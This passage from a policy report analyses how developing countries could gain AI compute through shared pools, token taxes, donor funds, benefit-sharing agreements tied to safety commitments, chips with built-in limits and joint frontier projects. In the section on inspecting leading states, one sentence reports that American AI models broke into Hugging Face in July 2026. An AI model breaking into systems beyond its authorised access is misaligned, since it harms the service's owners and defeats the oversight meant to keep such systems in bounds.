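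American export policy may also have affected WAICO's membership. Of the 37 members, 22 are on the American licence lists for advanced chips, counting China and using the older lists as they stood in early 2025. They include three of the five countries that Washington added in November. The overlap doesn't show that the licence rules caused any country to join, because most had several reasons and Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil joined before they were listed. But more than half the members would need American permission to put Nvidia chips in a shared WAICO data centre on their territory.

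### Regional pools and compute held in common

Countries that can't afford a useful cluster alone could buy one together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) connects such pools to the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without privatising them or handing them to the state. Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share eight features: clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, monitoring, penalties that started small, cheap ways to settle disputes, freedom from outside interference and, in large systems, several levels of organisation.

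Computing time is like fish or water in that an hour one university uses is unavailable to everyone else. But outsiders are easier to keep off a computer than out of a fishery, so a compute pool has less trouble with overuse by outsiders than with the power of whoever decides whose jobs run first.

The owner of the machines does not always control the pool. BigScience, an international group of more than 1,000 researchers, trained a 176-billion-parameter language model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. France owned the machine and granted the computing time, while the researchers chose the languages, collected the data and wrote the licence. Garrido-Merchán also counts the EU's shared supercomputers and the American National AI Research Resource as pooled compute. Users of these two have less control than the fishers Ostrom studied, because governments and public agencies set the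 main rules.

A hypothetical pool in West Africa shows how members could share control. Suppose Ghana, Senegal, Benin and Togo put in $30 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million to own and run 1,000 H100s in Accra for four years. The chips provide 8.76 million hours a year, which the members could divide like this:

- Half goes to the four countries in proportion to their payments. Togo's share is about 365,000 hours a year.
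- Two-fifths goes to the best applications from any member country, chosen by a panel that excludes the applicants' own institutions.
- The last tenth is for small requests on a first-come basis, so that a student doesn't have to compete with a company.

Each country in the pool could have one vote on the rules even though Ghana paid six times as much as Togo. Ghana might refuse without some protection for its money, such as a rule that three members must agree to any change. The pool could publish how many hours each user reserved and used. A university that kept letting its reservations lapse would first get a warning, then a smaller share.

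Ghana would still have extra power as the host, because it could cut off the electricity or seize the machines. A treaty could give a joint body ownership of the chips, but that wouldn't help much if Ghana ignored the treaty. A second site in Dakar would cost more and make each cluster less useful for large training runs, but it would keep some of the pool working during a dispute or a blackout.

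### Token taxes

A levy on AI use could give governments a regular income to spend on compute. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens when a company sells them to a user. At a 10% rate, a $1 bill would raise 10 cents in tax.

The AI company would pay the tax, but the compute provider running its model would count the tokens and report the amount due. The revenue would go to the country where the tokens are used. If someone in Buenos Aires used an American model running in Virginia, Argentina would collect the tax. An ordinary tax on the company's profits might instead go to the United States or a tax haven.

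The compute provider would check the token count in three stages:

1. It would compare the AI company's figures with its own records of usage, without looking inside the model.
2. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model.
3. As a last resort, an outside auditor would examine how the model generated its answers.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages need more research, so for now a government would need the third. Companies will resist this stage because it exposes trade secrets. When one company both develops the model and owns the data centre, as Google does, the same duties would apply, but the check is weaker because no independent party does the counting.

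Tokens are also an uneven unit of measurement, because models often split a sentence in one language into more tokens than the same sentence in another. A flat tax per token could therefore charge people more for using a language that the developer served badly. Irwin and colleagues would set separate standard rates for different languages. They would also exempt small AI companies and sales between businesses, so that the tax falls only on final consumption. This follows standard advice on taxing consumption, but it is hard to reconcile with their aim of replacing taxes on lost jobs, since a company that replaces its call centre with AI buys its tokens as a business, so its purchases would be exempt.

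Companies could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own chips. A tax on FLOP would be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues argue that it would shrink as models became more efficient. If a developer halved the computation needed to build a website, the FLOP tax would also halve, even though the website would be worth just as much.

Retaliation might be the greatest obstacle for a small country. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital services, and could do so again. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries introduce the tax together, since the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

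Unlike the UN's proposed levy, a token tax wouldn't move money from rich countries to poor ones. If Kenyans spent $40 million a year on taxable AI services, a 10% tax would raise $4 million, enough to rent about 180 H100s for a year. Kenyan users might pay part of the tax through higher prices. The United States and Germany would raise far more because their people use more AI. Countries could send a share of the revenue to a common fund, but they would have to negotiate that separately.

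### What $1 billion would buy

Assume that a fund pays $2.50 an hour for each H100, slightly more than the price used so far, to allow for support and small contracts. Then

$2.50 × 8,760 hours = $21,900 per chip for a year

$1 billion ÷ $21,900 ≈ 46,000 H100s

This is about 0.3% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted at the end of 2025. The largest American technology companies spend $1 billion on compute clusters roughly every 13 hours.

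For researchers, $1 billion still buys a lot of compute. It would fund 22 grants the size of the one India gave Sarvam, its largest grantee, or give 1,000 universities 46 chips each for a year. If all 46,000 chips were in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks. A pool rented from several companies couldn't easily do this. The money would also run out after a year, with frontier developers still far ahead.

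For ordinary use, the chips could run about 2,850 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each on 16 chips. At 10% of peak speed, which allows for waiting on memory, they could answer around 130 million questions a day, at 1,500 tokens each. That is about one question every 12 days for each of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token could answer many more.

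Adapting models takes so little compute that money for chips is hardly the limit. At this price, the earlier example of adapting a small model to Swahili with 10 billion tokens of text would cost about $850. Doing the same for 2,000 languages, roughly the number spoken in Africa, would cost $1.7 million, but most of those languages have nowhere near 10 billion tokens of text available.

A real fund would have less compute than this. If the UN raised its $3 billion, spent a third of it on compute and spread that over four years, it could rent about 11,400 H100s at a time, or less than 0.1% of the 2025 total.

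### Why donated compute can go to waste

#### Power and connections

A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs at least 1.25 megawatts, excluding cooling. If owning and running each chip costs $60,000 over four years, as in the West African example, a chip that runs continuously costs $1.71 an hour. Power cuts of six hours a day raise that to $2.28 per working hour, and users also lose any unsaved work. Renting abroad then costs little more and is much easier.

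Renting compute requires a good internet connection. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes, which a university could send in nine hours over a 10-megabit-per-second line. Ten terabytes of medical scans would take three months over the same line. A hospital might do better with a few local chips, even if they sat idle at night.

#### Empty machines and missing skills

In early 2026, India had users for less than a quarter of its committed chips, even though it has engineers, universities and start-ups that many recipients lack. If a donated cluster were used that little for four years, each hour of actual use would cost about $7.60, three times the rental price. Usage may rise as more projects start, but the chips will be older by then.

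Unused compute credits waste less of the recipient's money than unused chips it has bought, because the donor keeps the hardware. But they can make a programme look larger than it is. A fund that reports $100 million in donated credits may have delivered only the portion that recipients knew how to use.

#### Who gets the time

The best-prepared applicants tend to get the most compute, as Sarvam did in India. This may be sensible if many Indians use Sarvam's models, but an international fund run the same way could give most of its compute to applicants in Nairobi, Cape Town and Lagos. Paying for results makes this more likely, because a university with experienced staff can promise results with less risk of missing them.

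Small allocations like those the EU offers beginners can help, and a global fund could also reserve some computing time for each country. But reserved time that nobody uses is wasted, so the fund would need to let others use it at short notice.

#### What donors want in return

The United Nations imagines companies offering compute credits or services below market rates "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Some recipients would willingly accept that exchange, but a start-up that builds everything on one company's free cloud may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. A donor that hires the best local engineers could also worsen the brain drain that the UN fund is supposed to limit.

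A fund could reduce these problems by buying compute from several companies and letting recipients choose. It could also require software that works on more than one cloud. Companies might then donate less, since they give partly to win future customers.

#### Export rules for gifts

American export controls cover transfers as well as sales, so a charity can't avoid a licence by giving chips away. About a dozen of the 44 countries that the UN classed as least developed in 2025 are on the older American lists, including Laos, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A donor would need a licence before sending chips to Laos.

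Donors could put a pool in Kenya or Ghana, where ordinary buyers need no licence, and let people in restricted countries use it remotely. A pool that served large companies from embargoed countries would have to keep within the limit of about 760 H100s, but a few university projects would stay far below it. Sending Huawei chips instead would avoid the licences needed for Nvidia chips, but some legal risk would remain because the US government has issued a warning about using Huawei's.

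### Compute compared with data, skills and model access

This table shows what $10 million could buy. The chip and model prices are the same as above and in the earlier example of Kenyan clinics, but the wages are assumptions.

| Spending | What $10 million buys |
|---|---|
| Renting H100s at $2.50 an hour | 457 chips for one year |
| Owning H100s at $60,000 each | 167 chips for four years |
| Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.8 cents a question | 357 million questions |
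| Recording and checking language data at $5 an hour | 2 million hours of work |
| Engineers at $30,000 a year | 333 people for one year |

Buying chips provides more computing time than renting for the same money only if the chips are busy more than about 68% of the time. A new programme can't know whether it will reach this level, but it can rent first and buy once its users have kept a similar number of rented chips that busy for several months.

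Subsidised access to a hosted model could reach the most people quickly. At Fable's price, $1 billion would pay for about 98 million questions a day, not far below the number that 46,000 rented H100s could answer with an open-weight model. The same money would pay for more questions with a cheaper model. Governments would not have to hire engineers to run the service. But nothing would remain once the subsidy ended, and users would depend on a service that a foreign government could stop.

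Data lasts longer than chips or models. Garrido-Merchán notes that copying a dataset doesn't use it up, although someone has to keep it accurate and protect people's privacy. The UN document cites UK Biobank, a British health database that serves 30,000 researchers worldwide. A good collection of spoken Hausa could train this year's model and its replacement in 2030, when an H100 bought today would be nearly worthless. A community that paid for the data would still need rules about who may use it, or a foreign company could profit from it without giving anything back.

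Spending on skills may have the widest effect, but the evidence for particular programmes is weak. The UN document reports that over 87% of graduates from a German course for policymakers implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. It doesn't explain what it means for one graduate to implement a national strategy, or how many countries would have written one without the course. Trained people can also move abroad, but they have more reason to stay if they have interesting work and the compute to do it.

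A reasonable first budget for a tier 0 country would put most of the money into people and data, and use the rest to rent a few dozen chips and pay for hosted models in a few public services. A country such as Kenya, with more engineers and start-ups, could reasonably spend a larger share on compute. Either government would learn more from a year of records on who used the chips, and for what, than from a forecast written to win the grant.

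## Access to compute in exchange for safety commitments

Public funds for compute require little of recipients beyond sensible use. Several researchers have proposed a stricter exchange, in which a state accepts limits on AI development and gets compute or models in return. They call the supply side "benefit sharing", which means transferring AI resources or gains, such as compute, model access or revenue, to states that don't produce them. The American chip deals with the Gulf states share some of these elements, but the broader schemes are still proposals.

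### How the exchange works

Suppose Colombia joins such an agreement. The exchange has four steps:

1. Colombia passes a law that makes developers test and secure any model trained above an agreed amount of compute, and it lets inspectors into its large data centres.
2. The supplying states provide chips, cloud time or cheap access to models.
3. Inspectors compare what the data centres do with what Colombia has declared.
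4. If they find a breach and Colombia doesn't correct it, the suppliers cut off its access.

Colombia has to change its law at the start, while the benefits arrive over many years, so it takes most of the early risk. How much the suppliers can take back depends on what they gave. They can end cloud access in a day. They can't easily recover chips, but they can refuse to replace them. They can't recover money that Colombia has already spent.

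### The main designs

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits (especially with members in the Global South) and coordinate export controls so that outsiders couldn't undermine the rules. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

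Belfield proposes dividing similar work between two institutions modelled on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that comply with the agency's standards. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively, because their companies dominate the supply chain. The agreement would exempt over 99% of high-end chips, such as those in phones.

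*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade in ordinary goods as the incentive to comply. An international organisation would certify countries' regulations, and members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, compares it with how international bodies regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. If Colombia were uncertified, a Colombian clothing exporter could lose foreign customers because it used a local AI system to plan production. A state would therefore have a reason to comply even if it didn't want chips, but its main reward would be keeping trade it already had.

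*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares things suppliers could offer, including compute, access to AI systems and money. Suppliers could offer any of these as a reward for following safety rules. Cloud time gives suppliers more control than money does, because a cloud company can check what kind of work a customer is doing. O'Keefe wants recipient states to help design the agreement and choose among such benefits.

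| Design | What a member gets | What it accepts | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Cheap model access, inference capacity, training or cash | Frontier AI rules and shared export controls | Central inspectors, other members and powerful states' intelligence services | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Belfield | The right to import many advanced chips, and help with using AI | Safety standards and chip tracking | An international agency | No new advanced chips until it complies |
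| Trager and colleagues | Continued trade in goods made with AI | National rules that meet international standards | An international certifying body | Import bans |
| Dennis and colleagues | Compute, model access or money | Whatever the deal requires | Auditors or cloud companies | Loss of future benefits |

A state that left Belfield's agreement could keep the chips it had already imported. Belfield argues that this would help it only briefly, because companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive. O'Keefe is more worried about a state that leaves with both chips and model weights, and says that benefit sharing must empower recipients and withstand their defection. Doing both is hard because the assets that make a state most independent are also the most useful to it after it breaks the agreement.

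### Chips with built-in limits

Hardware-enabled guarantees might avoid this problem. A small security processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or block uses that broke agreed rules. Colombia could then own chips in Bogotá but be unable to use them for purposes the rules prohibit.

Belfield describes several possible limits. A chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers a signal. Slower links between chips could prevent an owner from combining thousands of them for a frontier training run, while still letting small groups of chips run existing models. A chip could also need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, or approval from several parties before joining a large training run.

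#### What exists and what doesn't

*Part III* of a report series on these guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the full system as a proposed technology. Manufacturers already make some of the parts, such as security modules and tamper-resistant hardware, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra have produced components that engineers could adapt. But commercial designs often have weaker security than an international agreement would need, because companies rush to sell their chips. The enclosure may be the hardest part, since engineers can't verify a physical barrier as rigorously as they can verify software.

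Countries would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. A country outside both blocs, such as Colombia, could trust the device as long as the blocs didn't conspire. In their illustration, this duplication raises the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

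They also suggest taking about one device in 1,000 for detailed testing. The chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − 0.999^n

Testing a sample of devices has a 63% chance of finding a compromised one if there are 1,000, but only a 10% chance if there are 100. It is therefore a reasonable defence against a secret training cluster, which needs many chips, but a poor one against model theft, which may take only one compromised device.

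#### Who holds the keys

If chips need a certificate to keep working, whoever issues the certificates can switch them off. Suppose five states share this power and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing to renew in a given year. If all five have to sign, the chips have a 23% chance of stopping each year. If any three signatures are enough, the chance is about 0.1%. Real allies don't decide independently, so if several followed the United States in refusing, the second figure would be much higher. The three-signature rule also makes enforcement harder, since two states that discovered a violation couldn't stop the chips on their own.

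The same question arises when someone wants to change the rules on the chips. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers or a large majority of members to agree, with basic rules that apply if they can't. If these rules always allowed owners to run existing models, Colombian hospitals could keep using their chips during a dispute about frontier training.

### Joint frontier projects

States could also share a single project that trains frontier models for all of them. Researchers often call this a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. Sastry and colleagues note that members could split the cost of a very large cluster, much as European states share the cost of particle accelerators.

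Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison than CERN, because frontier AI has military uses. The United States leads that programme, and allies that contribute more get more technology and earlier access. In an AI equivalent, the clusters would be in the United States, and the American government would probably consult its partners but make the final decisions. Allies could object or withdraw, and they would have some bargaining power because Dutch chipmaking machines, Asian chip factories and Canadian electricity could support a rival project. But Belfield doubts that the threat of a rival project is very credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

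Members could use the project's models over a network from a central site. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Local copies would protect members better against a sudden loss of access, but they would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from. Belfield also suggests that the project could get the newest chips first and later pass them on to licensed organisations in member states.

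#### How much training the project would take over

Some proposals would reserve all training above a certain size for a joint laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that sets this limit at 10^23 FLOP and bans training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The small Swahili model in the earlier example would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train from scratch, so a university that wanted it would have to ask the laboratory to train it. The compute that India granted to Sarvam would be just enough for a training run above the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP limit, which the treaty would ban.

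Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models above 10^24 FLOP, according to the same review. The Swahili model would fall below that threshold, and a developer above it would face oversight but wouldn't have to hand the work to a joint laboratory. A non-leading state should therefore check the treaty's threshold first. If the threshold is low, the state could lose ordinary research as well as a frontier programme it may never have been able to afford.

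#### What non-members would receive

Belfield's project doesn't guarantee anything to non-members. Belfield mentions a moral case for giving them a share, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI, but adds that many international agreements are closer to deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that provide genetic resources get a share of the benefits. Poorer countries might similarly offer training data or help in preventing misuse that could harm richer countries. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them.

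*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or buy AI systems for people whom companies serve badly, with money from members and development programmes. The Collaborative could offer membership and safe technology to countries that agreed to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI.

A Lawfare article on cooperation between the US and China points out that one person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A joint project could therefore share its models with non-members without taking them away from members. But somebody still has to pay for the chips that run the models, so a promise of access wouldn't mean much without a budget for inference.

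### Would Colombia join?

Ordinary buyers in Colombia, an upper-middle-income country, don't currently need an American licence for advanced chips. Suppose that suppliers offer Colombia five years' use of 5,000 H100s in the cloud, which would cost about $438 million at $2 per GPU-hour. They also offer $62 million of credit for hosted models. The package is worth $500 million if Colombia uses all of it.

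In return, Colombia would give up an estimated $150 million over the five years:

- $40 million for a regulator and inspections;
- $60 million of income from foreign customers that the agreement wouldn't let it host;
- $50 million for the option of training large models or changing suppliers later.

If the suppliers broke their promise halfway through, Colombia would have received $250 million of benefits but would have to spend $150 million on moving to other systems, leaving $100 million. With q as the chance that the suppliers keep their promise, the expected value of joining, in millions of dollars, is

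500 × q + 100 × (1 − q) − 150 = 400 × q − 50

Colombia should join if this is more than it could gain from compute available outside the agreement, such as Chinese chips and rented servers. These figures are invented, but they show how the decision depends on the supplier's reliability and the quality of the alternatives. The table gives Colombia's gain or loss from joining.

| Value of the outside alternative | Supply 90% reliable | 60% reliable | 30% reliable | Reliability needed |
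|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | +$260 million | +$140 million | +$20 million | 25% |
| $150 million | +$160 million | +$40 million | −$80 million | 50% |
| $250 million | +$60 million | −$60 million | −$180 million | 75% |

If Colombia used only a fifth of the cloud time, about the share of India's chips that were in use in early 2026, the package would be worth about $150 million. Joining then wouldn't be worthwhile, even if the supplier were perfectly reliable.

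Colombia would have more reason to join if it owned the chips. Suppose the package were still worth $500 million, but Colombia would be left with $300 million after a broken promise because its chips would keep running. If its outside alternative were worth a middling $150 million, joining would be worthwhile at almost any level of reliability. But most of this protection would disappear if the chips needed certificates from the suppliers, so Colombia should care a lot about who signs the certificates.

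The suppliers can also make joining more attractive by making the alternatives worse. Suppose Colombia's current freedom to buy chips is worth $300 million over five years. With 60% reliable supply, joining is worth $190 million, so Colombia refuses. If the suppliers then bar non-members from buying advanced chips, and the value of staying out falls to $50 million, Colombia joins. It is $140 million better off than if it had stayed out, but $110 million worse off than before the restriction. Dennis and colleagues warn of this kind of coercion, in which powerful states introduce new controls and then offer to ease them as a benefit. Wide membership would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement was good for the states that joined.

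### Can suppliers promise continued access?

An offer of compute can be withdrawn quickly, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) describe leverage for deals with other countries as one of the rule's three aims. Governments that aligned their policies with Washington's would get higher caps, but the administration suspended the rule after four months. A government that had changed its export laws to earn a higher cap would have taken on the burden of that change, even though the suspension also freed countries that had done nothing from the cap.

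Dennis and colleagues note that a broken promise can leave a recipient worse off than if it had never received the benefit. They also expect recipients to doubt promises of generosity, because only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Suppliers could make their promises more believable by delivering more at the start. They could also put money for later years in a fund that no single government controls, publish the grounds for ending access, and give notice before doing so except in an emergency. Colombia could phase in its own commitments, so that each new restriction took effect only after the matching delivery.

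Multilateral control of supply would help too. O'Keefe suggests that states coordinating export controls may want formal procedures to restrain the impulses of their most powerful members. For instance, if several supplying states had to vote before cutting off a recipient, a change of government in Washington wouldn't be enough to shut off chips already installed.

But a vote can't make the United States license the next generation of chips. If it refused, the other supplying states could threaten to withhold machines or memory, though this would also hurt their own companies. Multilateral control is therefore likely to protect a recipient's existing chips for a few years, but not to guarantee their replacement.

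### Could recipients approach the frontier?

Colombia would need about 19 months to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run with 5,000 H100s, which is too slow to make it a frontier developer. A grant of 100,000 chips, the planned size of one European gigafactory, might be enough to make it one.

The suppliers can keep the risk low by offering cloud time, limiting the number of chips in one place, or slowing the links between them. Colombia could still run models for clinics and schools under these measures, but they wouldn't stop someone from removing the safeguards of an open-weight model, which takes very little compute. The suppliers would have to prevent that by keeping the weights of dangerous models out of the package.

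The risk is greater with states that have a serious chance of reaching the frontier. Dennis and colleagues describe models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between states and encourages the laggard to join a race it would otherwise avoid. Sharing money or finished services can have the opposite effect, because the laggard loses less if it doesn't compete. Suppliers might therefore offer an ambitious state a share of AI revenue and plenty of inference, but be much more careful about sharing training clusters and technical knowledge.

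### Who inspects the leading states?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty places the main duty to accept inspections on states without nuclear weapons, and most states have tolerated this inequality. An AI agreement could easily repeat the pattern. Colombia would open its few data centres to inspectors to get chips. The United States and China, which have most of the compute and the most dangerous models, would need nothing from Colombia, so they could refuse inspections themselves. Inspections of Colombian data centres would have missed the American models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

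In theory, O'Keefe's proposal avoids this problem, because every member has to regulate the frontier AI in its own territory. Most of the work would therefore fall on the leading states. Members would also assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do, which sets international standards against money laundering. A Colombian expert could help review American regulation. But O'Keefe concedes that governments may regulate their national champions leniently, and that it may be harder to get governments to regulate AI they develop themselves.

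Hardware guarantees could make inspection more equal if the same rules applied to chips in Virginia and Bogotá. Aarne and Petrie suggest that representatives of each major bloc should be present at the factories that make the guarantee processors. Colombia might not have the staff to check these factories alone, but it could pay for a joint inspection team with other small states. The team would also need access to the leading states' largest data centres, and companies would demand protection for their trade secrets. The terms of access may take a long time to negotiate. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its model inspection agreement about 13 years after it was founded.

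Any penalty must also work against a powerful state. In the basic version of the plan by Trager and colleagues, each government would decide whether to restrict trade with an uncertified country, and few would willingly block American goods. In the stronger version, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, so punishing the United States would not require a new political decision. A government could still repeal the law, and the threat would be weak unless large markets such as the EU took part.

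The plan also covers only civilian AI, not systems that a government builds for its military or intelligence services. That exclusion may be necessary to get the leading states to sign, but it would also let them move their most dangerous work out of the inspectors' reach. A country receiving compute could therefore reasonably ask for more compute, or to be inspected less, in exchange for accepting the exclusion.
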